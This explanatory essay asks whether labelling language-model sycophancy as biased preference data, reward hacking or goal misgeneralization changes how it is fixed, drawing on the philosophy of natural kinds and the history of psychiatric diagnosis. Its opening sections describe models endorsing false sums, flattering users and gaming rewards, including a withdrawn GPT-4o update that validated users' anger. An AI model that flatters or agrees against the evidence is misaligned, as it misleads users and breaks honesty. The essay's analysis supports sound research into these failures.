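# Does the Category We Assign a Model Failure Change How We Fix It? The Case of Sycophancy

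## What sycophancy is and where in training it could arise

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence or the user's interests warrant. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user writes "I believe 18 - 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks the answer is. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, but answers 6 when the user asks the same question without offering an opinion. The neutral question helps distinguish sycophancy from incompetence, because a model that could not subtract might also answer 5. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore based their analysis on questions that a model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer.

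Researchers use the term factual sycophancy for the narrower failure in which a model endorses a user's false claim that it would reject if the user had not made it. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and colleagues asked models to judge wrong additions. All but the smallest model rejected them close to 100% of the time, but when the prompt said that the user agreed with the wrong sum, all of the models tended to change their answer and agree too. Newer models still do this, to very different degrees. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added a user's suggested answer to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so those rates include some useful corrections. Many researchers also use "sycophancy"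 for flattery, echoing political opinions and uncritical emotional support, though they disagree on whether these belong together.

Nothing in the answer 5 shows how the model came to give it. The possible explanations point to different stages of training.

### The stages that make an assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and has no particular role as an assistant. In ordinary writing, people often go along with the last speaker, so a base model could already lean towards a number that someone has just stated.

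The next stage is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update it had to withdraw, describes these as ideal responses from humans or existing models. If the examples are full of warm agreement with the user, the model will learn to agree warmly too.

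Then the developers gather preference data. A rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. One answer to the subtraction question might be a polite correction, and another might be a cheerful "5". The data records only which answer the rater chose, not the reason, which could be accuracy, tone, length or a hurried guess.

People cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model on the raters' comparisons to predict their choices and score any answer. Most researchers call this a reward model, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) calls it a preference model. The second model has to infer what the raters cared about from thousands of choices recorded without reasons.

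The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant, called the policy in this role, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Some add another round where a program checks answers to math or coding problems. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

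### Three histories of the same answer

At least three histories could lead through these stages to the same 5. Each has a name in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

Perhaps the raters preferred agreement. Enough of them may have picked the cheerful 5 over the polite correction, because they did not check the sum or did not enjoy the correction. The reward model would then have learned their preference accurately, and RLHF would have trained the policy to agree. Sharma and colleagues are usually cited for this account, which blames biased preference data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, made its last step exact by showing that sycophancy grows when agreeing answers make up a larger share of the starting model's high-scoring answers than of its answers overall. The natural fix is to improve the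 comparisons, by hiring raters who know the subject or checking their verdicts against the truth. Failing that, developers could subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, which is the correction Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive.

Now suppose the raters judged well. Most people who state a sum state it correctly, so in the comparisons the better answer usually also agrees with the user. A reward model trained on these comparisons could end up rewarding agreement itself. The designers wanted correct answers, but agreeing scores well and is easier than checking the arithmetic, so the model learns to agree. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Some authors prefer the term "specification gaming", which means nearly the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies sycophancy as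 reward hacking, along with padding answers with extra length. On this account, the problem lies in the reward model and in how strongly training optimizes for its scores. A developer who accepted this account would correct the scoring or optimize less strongly for it.

In the remaining history, every score the model received was the one its designers would have given. But the users in the training conversations were seldom wrong, or were happy to be corrected, so pleasing the user and helping the user earned the same scores, and the model learned to please. The two goals call for different answers only when a user insists on something false, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes this type of failure, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. The standard example,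 which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells, is a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Better scoring would not have helped, because the scoring was already correct. The fix is to vary the training situations, which for sycophancy means including conversations where the user is wrong and the helpful answer disappoints them.

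Alignment writers often sort such failures into outer misalignment, where the training objective is flawed, and inner misalignment, where the objective is sound but the model learns the wrong thing from it. Biased preference data and reward hacking count as outer misalignment, while goal misgeneralization counts as inner misalignment.

These categories overlap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines specification gaming broadly enough to include flawed training data, so the definition covers raters' preference for agreement. The same document uses sycophancy as a worked example and offers two possible reasons for it. Raters may have rewarded answers that matched their views, or some part of the model may infer the user's sentiment and use it to shape the answer. It warns that the two may not be clearly separable. The biased rewards could themselves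 have produced the part that infers sentiment. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), point out that a flawed objective and a bad generalization can occur together in one system. Wang and colleagues go further and list goal misgeneralization among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, which discards the distinction Shah and colleagues draw between a flawed specification and a wrong goal learned under a correct one.

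The repairs are also similar. A developer would fix a reward model that rewards agreement by adding comparisons in which the user is mistaken, and a misgeneralized goal by adding conversations in which the user is mistaken. The two kinds of data enter the pipeline at different points, but the developer could well commission both from the same team in the same week.

### How the word entered alignment writing

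The word "sycophancy" was tied to a theory of causes before anyone used it for a measurement. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who have plans of their own. The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, which could produce any of the three.

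Cotra was writing about the motives of powerful future systems, and used "sycophant" for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser that earns approval by making its customers money and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. The example involves more than one of the later categories, since the evaluators approve of the wrong thing and the model has also taken approval as its goal.

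A year later, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, devised a way to measure sycophancy. In their prompts, a user gave a short biography and a set of views, then asked a question on which people disagree. They scored how often the model chose the answer that fitted the user. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), Perez and colleagues introduced sycophancy as a systematic bias resulting from RLHF. But their own results did not fit that description well. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion, and RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

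Sharma and colleagues then cited both predecessors and defined sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, but they too measured behaviour: biased feedback, abandoned answers and repeated mistakes. The everyday word also implies a motive. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected dictionary definitions, most of which mention flattery to gain some advantage. Calling the answer 5 sycophantic therefore hints at why the model gave it. Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has measured how people perceive the behaviour.

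### The argument that the category should change the fix

Researchers who argue over these labels usually take it that something practical hangs on the answer. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A category names a cause.
2. Different causes need different remedies.
3. We can tell which cause is at work.
4. So the category should change the fix.

Step 1 would be false if failures were labelled by how they look or by which research community studied them first, or if one label covered several causes. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could increase or decrease sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately by intervening inside a model, and concluded that a shared behavioural label does not guarantee a shared mechanism. It is also reasonable to draw categories without making any claim about causes, as Google DeepMind did when it grouped its broad risk areas by which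 mitigations they call for. But if the remedy defines the category, the two match by definition, so the category cannot be evidence for the remedy.

Step 2 would be false if a remedy worked regardless of how the sycophancy arose. The withdrawn ChatGPT update seems to be an example. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier version, which took about a day. Neither step required anyone to decide between reward hacking and biased preference data. But a rollback discards the good parts of an update with the bad, and doesn't prevent the problem from recurring. OpenAI did go on to look for causes, and its early assessment was that several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up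 and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So step 2 may be true for the next training run even if it is false for the emergency repair.

Step 3 is probably the most likely to fail. It fails if the different histories leave the same traces, and the answer 5 alone fits all of them. To tell the histories apart, an investigator would want the raters' comparisons, the reward model's scores for right and wrong answers, tests in situations unlike those in training, and copies of the model from each stage. Companies rarely publish these for their commercial models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used open models for this reason, but findings on open models also conflict. It found that training on preferences raised sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter version of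 OLMo 3 by only two to four percentage points on each of three tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage in an OLMo 3 model of the same size. The studies used different tests, which may account for much of the gap.

Finding the stage where sycophancy arises would not settle its cause, because all three histories run through preference training and so each predicts a jump there. A tendency already present in the base model is harder for any of them to explain, since at that stage no rater has compared answers and no reward model exists. Yao and colleagues report one such tendency: every base model they tested gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. The cause may also be something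 other than these three histories. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information, in which the user's bare assertion counts for too much.

Even if the first three steps hold, step 4 also assumes that whoever is doing the repair can apply the matching remedy without unreasonable expense or effort. A hospital that licenses a finished model cannot collect new preference data for it, even with a good diagnosis. The conclusion is also about what engineers should do, which may differ from what they actually do. If they patch the reward because a colleague said "reward hacking", the category has changed the fix whether or not steps 1 to 3 are true.

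## What makes a category useful for explanation and treatment

An engineer who hears that a model's flattery is reward hacking will probably expect fixes for other cases of reward hacking to help. That expectation is reliable only to the extent that what people learn from some cases of reward hacking holds for the rest. Philosophers of science call a category with this property projectable, and they have long disagreed about which categories are projectable and why. Most of their examples come from chemistry, biology and medicine.

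The debate centres on natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. "Natural" applies to the grouping, so an element that exists only in laboratories can still belong to a natural kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". If we know that a lump of metal is gold, we can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids. We can infer very little else about a pair of boots from the fact that it costs less than $100.

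A category can fit every observation so far and still lead to bad predictions about new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is first observed before 2050 and is green, or if it is first observed later and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue. The same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds found after 2050 will be green and the second implies that they will be blue. Nobody expects them to be blue, but it is hard to say why. W. V. O. Quine's answer was that projectable words, the ones we can use to generalize from observed cases to new ones, refer to kinds, whose members are similar to each other. But everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so this answer needs an account of which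 similarities matter.

### Jade

Jade, unlike the invented category grue, is a real category, but it has a related problem. *Are Psychiatric Kinds 'Real'?* (Beebee and Sabbarton-Leary, 2010) explains that a stone is jade if it is either jadeite or nephrite, which are chemically distinct minerals. The category is easy to apply, since any two mineralogists with a laboratory will agree on whether a stone is jade.

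Suppose someone measures the density of a hundred pieces of jade, and all of them happen to be jadeite. The measurements will agree closely, but the result will be wrong for nephrite, the other mineral called jade, which is less dense. Measuring another thousand pieces of jadeite would not help. A mixed sample could be worse, because its average density would be true of neither mineral. A benchmark that averages a model's flattery with its false agreement could have the same fault. The solution for jade is to split the category and measure each mineral separately.

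Some findings do apply to both jadeite and nephrite. If jewellers learn that customers will pay more for a jade ring than for a green glass one, they can rely on this for either mineral, because it depends on how people treat jade and not on its chemistry. Whether "jade" is projectable therefore depends on the property. Even the split into two minerals is too coarse for some purposes. Beebee and Sabbarton-Leary note that iron can replace some or all of the magnesium in nephrite, so a chemist who cared about iron would have to split nephrite again.

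In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock reports that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim concluded in 1992 that psychological kinds are not proper scientific kinds if different physical states can realize them, as may happen when a human and a squid both feel pain. McClamrock rejects this conclusion. It does seem too strong, since biologists find the category "predator" useful even though it covers jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks. Sycophancy is also a category of behaviour. If several different processes inside models produce it, findings about its effect on users might still hold for all of them, but findings about how to remove it might not.

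### Rival accounts of a good grouping

Essentialists hold that the members of a good category all share an internal property that nothing else has and that explains their other properties. Chemical elements are the standard example. Every hydrogen atom has exactly one proton, and no atom of any other element does. This structure explains which bonds hydrogen forms, and those bonds help explain why the gas is colourless and burns easily. There are no borderline cases between hydrogen and helium, which the essentialist Brian Ellis takes as evidence that the world itself is divided into kinds.

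Essentialism fits biological species badly. Members of a species vary, and biologists struggle to find a trait that all of them share and no other organism has. Even if they found one, a mutation could remove it in the next generation. Ellis and others respond by restricting natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry. Beebee and Sabbarton-Leary think this excludes too much, because biologists use the concept of a species to predict and explain a great deal. They also question the chemical example. Carbon-14 and oxygen-16 both have eight neutrons, but chemists sort atoms by protons, and the structure of the atoms alone doesn't explain that choice. Chemists sort by protons because atoms with the same number of protons mostly react alike, so they use even the essentialist's best example for its success in prediction.

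Richard Boyd developed a looser account of natural kinds from the late 1980s onwards, largely with species in mind. He called a natural kind a homeostatic property cluster. Tsou's *Biological Essentialism, Projectable Human Kinds, and Psychiatric Classification* sets out the theory in three parts. First, a family of properties tends to occur together. Second, this happens because some of the properties favour the others, because underlying mechanisms maintain them, or both. Third, people apply the kind's name to things in which most of the properties cluster in this way. No single property is necessary, so a horse with three legs is still a horse. Common ancestry, interbreeding and shared patterns of development keep the features of horses together, which is why a vet can learn about one horse by studying others.

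Boyd's account does not handle variation within a species well. Different genes give humans different blood types, and the theory does not settle whether to group people by the mechanisms they share or by the ones that differ. It also fits the chemical elements poorly, because having 79 protons is a state, not a mechanism. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) argue more generally that the theory excludes many kinds that scientists use and includes others that scientists do not recognize.

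In 1981, John Dupré argued for promiscuous realism, the view that things resemble each other in many real ways and "none of these relations is privileged". Botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners don't call them lilies. Both groupings rest on real features of the plants, and each suits the people who use it. But by the same reasoning, left-handed people are a natural kind. They share a real property that a scissors manufacturer needs to know about, but a scientist can infer little else about them from it. A promiscuous realist can add that scientists should prefer categories that carry a lot of information, and anyone choosing a remedy would rely mainly on that added condition.

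In *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification*, the psychologist Peter Zachar (2002) argues that usefulness helps decide what belongs in a category. Zachar accepts that things have internal structures but denies that structure alone settles membership. He imagines that Earth joins a galactic community with a gold-based currency. What people on Earth call gold turns out to be too common to serve as its basis, so the currency depends on a particular isotope instead. Humans would then have a reason to distinguish that isotope from other gold, even though the atoms had not changed.

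Diagnoses such as "fever of unknown origin" are a problem for the idea of practical kinds. De Canson points out in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) that patients with this diagnosis share only a symptom. The label is useful in a hospital because the next doctor learns from it that the usual explanations have failed, but no doctor could use it to choose a cure. Zachar could fairly answer that a category may help doctors keep track of patients without helping to cure them, but then we can't call a category practical without saying what it is for.

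Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, tried to keep the flexibility of practical kinds while tying diagnoses to causes. They objected that practical kinds do not require a diagnosis to rest on shared causal processes, a requirement that matters if psychiatrists want to link disorders to their causes. They also thought essentialism unsuitable, because psychiatric disorders have many causes and blurred edges. On their view, a disorder is a mechanistic property cluster, a set of features produced and maintained by a network of mechanisms at several levels. For instance, low mood might disturb sleep, and poor sleep might lower mood further. Patients can be central or marginal examples of a disorder.

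This account seems to fit many disorders better than its rivals do, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many disorders there are. Depression and anxiety often occur together. If the mechanisms behind each also contribute to the other, a psychiatrist could describe one large network or two that overlap, and both descriptions could be accurate. The philosopher Carl Craver, who proposed the account with two co-authors, had explained why two years earlier.

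### Craver's objection

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that classifying things by their mechanisms still depends on human convention, because people have to decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism stops and the next starts. Boyd had hoped that mechanisms would determine the boundaries between kinds regardless of anyone's interests. Craver doubted that a theory that relies so much on convention could objectively settle scientists' disagreements about classification.

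De Canson uses multiple sclerosis to illustrate the problem. In this disease, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and draw other immune cells to the site. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts signals along the nerves. But the mechanism could equally be said to start earlier, with whatever triggered the T cells, or end later, with the bladder problems that some patients develop. How much detail to include is also a choice. In the relapsing-remitting form, other immune cells repair some of the myelin and the symptoms ease for a while, but in the primary-progressive form this repair never happens. The two forms have one mechanism and are one disease when described broadly, but they have two mechanisms and could be two diseases when described in more detail. More detailed observation would not settle the question, because doctors can agree on everything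 the cells do and still disagree about how many mechanisms or diseases there are.

The same choice arises with a model that says 18 − 12 = 5 because the user believes it. A researcher might describe the mechanism as "the model gives too much weight to what the user says". That description could also cover a model that echoes its user's politics, while a more detailed one might separate the two. So even a complete map of the network's internals might not settle whether sycophancy is one failure or several.

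De Canson also distinguishes between the historical cause of a disease and its underlying cause, which applies directly to the three histories of sycophancy. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another heart disease. The historical cause is the same, but de Canson counts these as different diseases because different processes sustain them. By this rule, two models that agree with users through the same internal process have the same failure, even if one acquired it from biased raters and the other from a misgeneralized goal. This classification suits someone repairing a finished model, where the history may not matter, but not a developer planning the next training run, who needs to know which part of the training to change. The two can agree on the facts and still need different classifications, which supports Craver's view that mechanisms do not settle a classification until someone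 supplies a purpose.

### The realist reply

De Canson accepts that the choice between one disease and two depends on practical interests, and argues that this is harmless. Doctors already treat multiple sclerosis as a single disease in some contexts and distinguish its forms in others. The choice is also limited to groupings that the causes allow. No single mechanism underlies both heart disease and multiple sclerosis but no other condition, and nobody's interests could create one.

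Tsou makes a more ambitious case for classifying by causes, arguing that medical and psychiatric categories give robust predictions only when their members share internal biological properties and mechanisms. His example is phenylketonuria, in which infants lack a liver enzyme. Without it, phenylalanine, a substance in food, interferes with the growth of myelin in the brain. A diet free of phenylalanine during a critical period lets the myelin develop normally. The diet works in any country and continues to work because the biology stays the same. Tsou contrasts this prediction with ones that depend on social arrangements, such as who is more likely to face arrest in the United States, which may be accurate today and fail when the society changes. The philosopher Ian Hacking doubted that diagnostic categories could be stable, because a diagnosis can change how a person behaves, but Tsou replies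 that a diagnosis of HIV does not change the virus.

Tsou also accepts that there is no uniquely correct way to classify biological kinds, so his position is closer to Craver's than it first appears. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, tries to limit the role of human interests by proposing that natural kinds are the categories that would serve agents with many different aims and abilities, not only humans. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, finds it defensible to put human interests at the centre of an account of kinds but denies that the result is realism in the traditional sense. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, argue that the theory becomes too thin if it avoids Craver's objection more directly, by no longer mentioning the causes of clustering.

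The debate over realism matters little for repair, because both sides can agree that once a purpose is chosen, the facts determine whether a category serves it. Tsou's demand for shared internal mechanisms matters more in practice, though it may be too strict for AI systems. Developers replace models often, so a category that gave reliable predictions for only two or three generations would still be useful.

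### Three tests

Kincaid and Sullivan, in *Classifying Psychopathology*, state a standard that avoids most of the metaphysics. A psychiatric category should group phenomena that have the same type of causal explanation and respond similarly to the same kinds of intervention. If it does neither, psychiatrists have a reason to revise or abandon it.

These two requirements can come apart. In a chapter that Kincaid and Sullivan summarize, Dan Stein recalls a widespread belief that psychiatric drugs could be used to tell mental disorders apart, since different drugs act on different parts of the brain's chemistry. But the drugs turned out to have diffuse effects, and mild depression responds to a placebo alone. A shared response to treatment is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Kincaid and Sullivan also note that the authors of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual aimed chiefly at getting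 clinicians to agree, which is a further thing a category can do well or badly. It helps to test for each separately:

- **Agreement:** Do different judges, working independently, sort the same cases in the same way?
- **Projection:** Do findings about some members hold for members that nobody has studied yet?
- **Intervention:** Does one remedy work on all the members?

PKU does well on all three if the diet starts early enough. Jade passes the agreement test but fails the projection test for anything that depends on chemistry. Multiple sclerosis supports many projections, including that scans will show lesions and that disability will tend to increase. It does worse on intervention because, as de Canson notes, patients with the same presentation do not all respond alike to a given treatment, for reasons that are still unclear.

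A category can be useful even when people disagree about which cases belong in it. In neurosyphilis, for example, a bacterium causes psychiatric symptoms. Doctors who had only the symptoms to go on could easily have disagreed about which patients had the disease, but everyone who had it shared that cause, and an antibiotic that kills the bacterium treats the infection in all of them.

Fever passes the intervention test in a limited way. Paracetamol will usually lower a patient's temperature whatever the infection, so "fever" is a useful category for lowering temperature but not for curing the infection. Similarly, OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o could reduce sycophancy without anyone having to identify its cause.

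The intervention test probably matters most to an engineer, but nobody can run it in full. A developer might show that penalizing agreement stops a model from endorsing false sums. The prediction that the same penalty would stop the model from praising a bad poem is only as reliable as the assumption that both behaviours belong in one category.

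## What psychiatry learned from revising its diagnoses

Like that developer, psychiatrists have long had to choose treatments for problems whose causes they mostly don't know. They recognize most disorders by how patients feel and behave. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) first listed its categories in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) in 1952 and has redrawn many of them since. Researchers can therefore check what else changed when a category did, including whether doctors treated patients differently.

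### From presumed causes to lists of symptoms

DSM-I (1952) and DSM-II (1968) grouped many disorders by what psychiatrists believed had caused them. Psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry at the time, and Tsou's *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification, and the history of the DSM* traces the categories to psychoanalytic theories of how mental illness develops. Under DSM-II, for instance, a phobia was a neurosis in which the patient had unconsciously shifted a fear from its real object to another one. A doctor who gave this diagnosis to someone afraid of lifts was accepting a theory of what had caused the fear. That theory also implied a treatment, helping the patient uncover the original fear.

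Hospital statistics were an early sign that doctors were using the labels differently. American hospitals recorded far more schizophrenia than British ones, and far less manic depression. In the 1960s a team from both countries, the US-UK Diagnostic Project, investigated whether this was because the patients differed or the doctors did. Its psychiatrists interviewed newly admitted patients in New York and London in the same structured way and made their own diagnoses. The hospitals had diagnosed schizophrenia in 62% of the 192 New York patients and 34% of the 174 London patients. The project's psychiatrists diagnosed it in 29% of the New York patients and 35% of the London patients, so most of the difference had come from the doctors.

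Members of the project also showed films of patient interviews to psychiatrists in both countries. For one patient, 69% of the American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. An American paper on treating schizophrenia and a British one could therefore be about quite different patients. The difference in diagnoses doesn't prove that the British were right, and the project's own diagnoses may have leaned towards London practice because it relied heavily on an interview developed there.

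American psychiatrists had other reasons to want clearer definitions. Tsou mentions that patients needed a diagnosis to claim the cost of treatment, and that new drugs had begun to help with some severe disorders, which made it more important to identify the disorder a patient had. Robert Spitzer, who chaired the task force for DSM-III (1980), replaced most of the theories with checklists. To diagnose major depression, a doctor now had to find low mood or a loss of interest, plus at least four of eight other symptoms, such as poor sleep or thoughts of death, for at least two weeks. A psychoanalyst and a pharmacologist could use the same checklist even if they held different theories of depression.

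This was the task force's main justification for the change. It expected theories of cause to put off clinicians who held other theories, and it kept causes only where they were well established. Spitzer and his colleagues mostly believed that mental disorders were distinct biological diseases, but they considered the existing accounts of the causes too speculative to base definitions on.

After 1980, psychiatrists deliberately defined most diagnoses without naming a cause, whereas the term "reward hacking" does name one. These diagnoses could guide treatment only if patients with similar symptoms also happened to respond to the same treatments.

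### Measuring agreement

Spitzer's task force wanted above all to make diagnosis reliable, so that two doctors who saw the same patient would reach the same conclusion. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two doctors who made diagnoses at random would still agree about many patients. Psychiatric researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

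κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians interview the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. They both diagnose it in 15 patients and both rule it out in 55, so they agree on 70%. If each had picked 30 patients at random, we would expect both to pick 9% of the patients (0.3 × 0.3) and neither to pick 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for a chance agreement of 58%. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Despite the 70% overall agreement, each clinician confirmed only half of the other's diagnoses of depression.

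The correction matters even more for rare conditions. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in 5 of the same 100 patients but never choose the same patient, they still agree on 90 of the 100, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The same could happen when two people label chatbot answers for sycophancy, if few answers are sycophantic.

Before the APA published DSM-5 in 2013, researchers tested the draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing about any earlier diagnosis. The table gives some of the kappas in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, pooled where more than one centre tested a disorder.

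| Diagnosis | Kappa | Researchers' rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | Very good |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.61 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
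| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder | 0.25 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | Unacceptable |

Spitzer and two colleagues had objected to these ratings before the results came out. In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* they pointed out that researchers who studied skin lesions in children had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The DSM-5 researchers counted anything from 0.40 as good. Pooling also hid large differences between centres. The pooled kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.56, but it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio.

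The result for depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, attracted the most attention. The criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording could not explain the low kappa. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, and in many of them two clinicians had rated a video of the same conversation. The DSM-5 trials did not select patients this way, and many patients had several problems. The kappa was probably low because the test was harder and more realistic.

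The disagreement may also reflect how clinicians divide up a patient's symptoms. Suppose someone sleeps badly, drinks heavily, worries constantly and has lost interest in life after a traumatic event. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, while another thinks PTSD accounts for everything. They noticed the same symptoms but agree only about PTSD. The DSM-5 researchers offered this as one explanation of why agreement was so high for PTSD and so low for depression. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis for people with some symptoms of each, added to the problem because clinicians could not reliably tell it apart from depression or generalized anxiety disorder.

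### Why agreement did not bring validity

Psychiatrists could agree perfectly on which patients have depression even if it were several disorders, just as mineralogists can agree on which stones are jade although jade is two minerals. To test whether a diagnosis is valid, researchers check whether the patients who receive it have more in common than the symptoms used to select them, such as a typical course of illness, a shared response to treatment, a tendency for the illness to run in families, or similar laboratory findings.

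Many DSM categories do poorly on these tests. Under DSM-5, a doctor can diagnose major depression when a patient has any five of nine symptoms, as long as one is low mood or loss of interest, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. They may also need different treatment. According to the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, antidepressants work much less well in patients who are also anxious, and severity helps identify the patients who respond specifically to medication. The DSM-IV criteria captured neither anxiety nor severity, so the DSM-5 task force let doctors add "with anxious distress" to the diagnosis.

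Tsou blames the checklists. When a category is defined only by symptoms, its members may not share a cause. He compares schizophrenia with histrionic personality disorder, which both have clear criteria that look much the same on the page. He thinks the symptoms of schizophrenia have identifiable biological causes, because drugs that reduce dopamine activity in one pathway of the brain relieve delusions and hallucinations, and large doses of stimulants, which increase that activity, can produce them. He finds no such evidence for histrionic personality disorder, which doctors diagnose from features such as theatrical behaviour and discomfort at not being the centre of attention.

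He proposes keeping the symptom lists but requiring evidence that biological mechanisms produce the symptoms on them. That would remove some doubtful categories. But much of his evidence comes from the effects of drugs, which are a weak guide to causes. Antipsychotics, for instance, also calm people with mania.

In 2010, Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), described how a provisional category can become very hard to remove. He called this reification, which means treating a working definition as if it were a thing scientists had found in nature. DSM categories were supposed to be open to revision. But funders, journals and drug regulators came to expect DSM diagnoses, so researchers recruited patients who met the criteria for one disorder and compared them with healthy people. With this design, researchers can find an average difference between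 the groups, but they cannot discover that half of the patients belong with people who have another diagnosis, because they never recruited those people. Each study adds to the literature on the category and makes it look better established. The diagnostic manuals that some researchers have proposed for AI systems could have the same effect if benchmarks and grants were organized around their entries.

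Reification also encourages circular explanations. In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, a 2026 review in *JAMA Psychiatry*, the psychologist Eiko Fried points out that being a giraffe does not cause an animal to have a long neck, since people call it a giraffe partly because of its neck. Likewise, generalized anxiety disorder does not cause bad sleep, because the diagnosis only summarizes a set of problems that includes bad sleep. "The model flattered the user because it is sycophantic" is circular in the same way.

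### Starting from causes, or from dimensions

NIMH tried to escape the circle by paying for research that did not start from the DSM. It began its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project around 2010, and in 2013 its director, Thomas Insel, announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. Under RDoC, researchers choose a basic function, such as the response to threat or to reward, and study it at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and what people report about themselves. For example, they might measure the fear responses of everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnoses, and see whether the people with unusually strong responses have anything else in common.

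If this works, it could identify groups of patients who share a mechanism and perhaps a treatment. But RDoC is a research framework, and doctors cannot use it to make a diagnosis. It also depends on NIMH having chosen the right functions to study. A mechanism that involves several of those functions could be as hard to find under RDoC as under the DSM.

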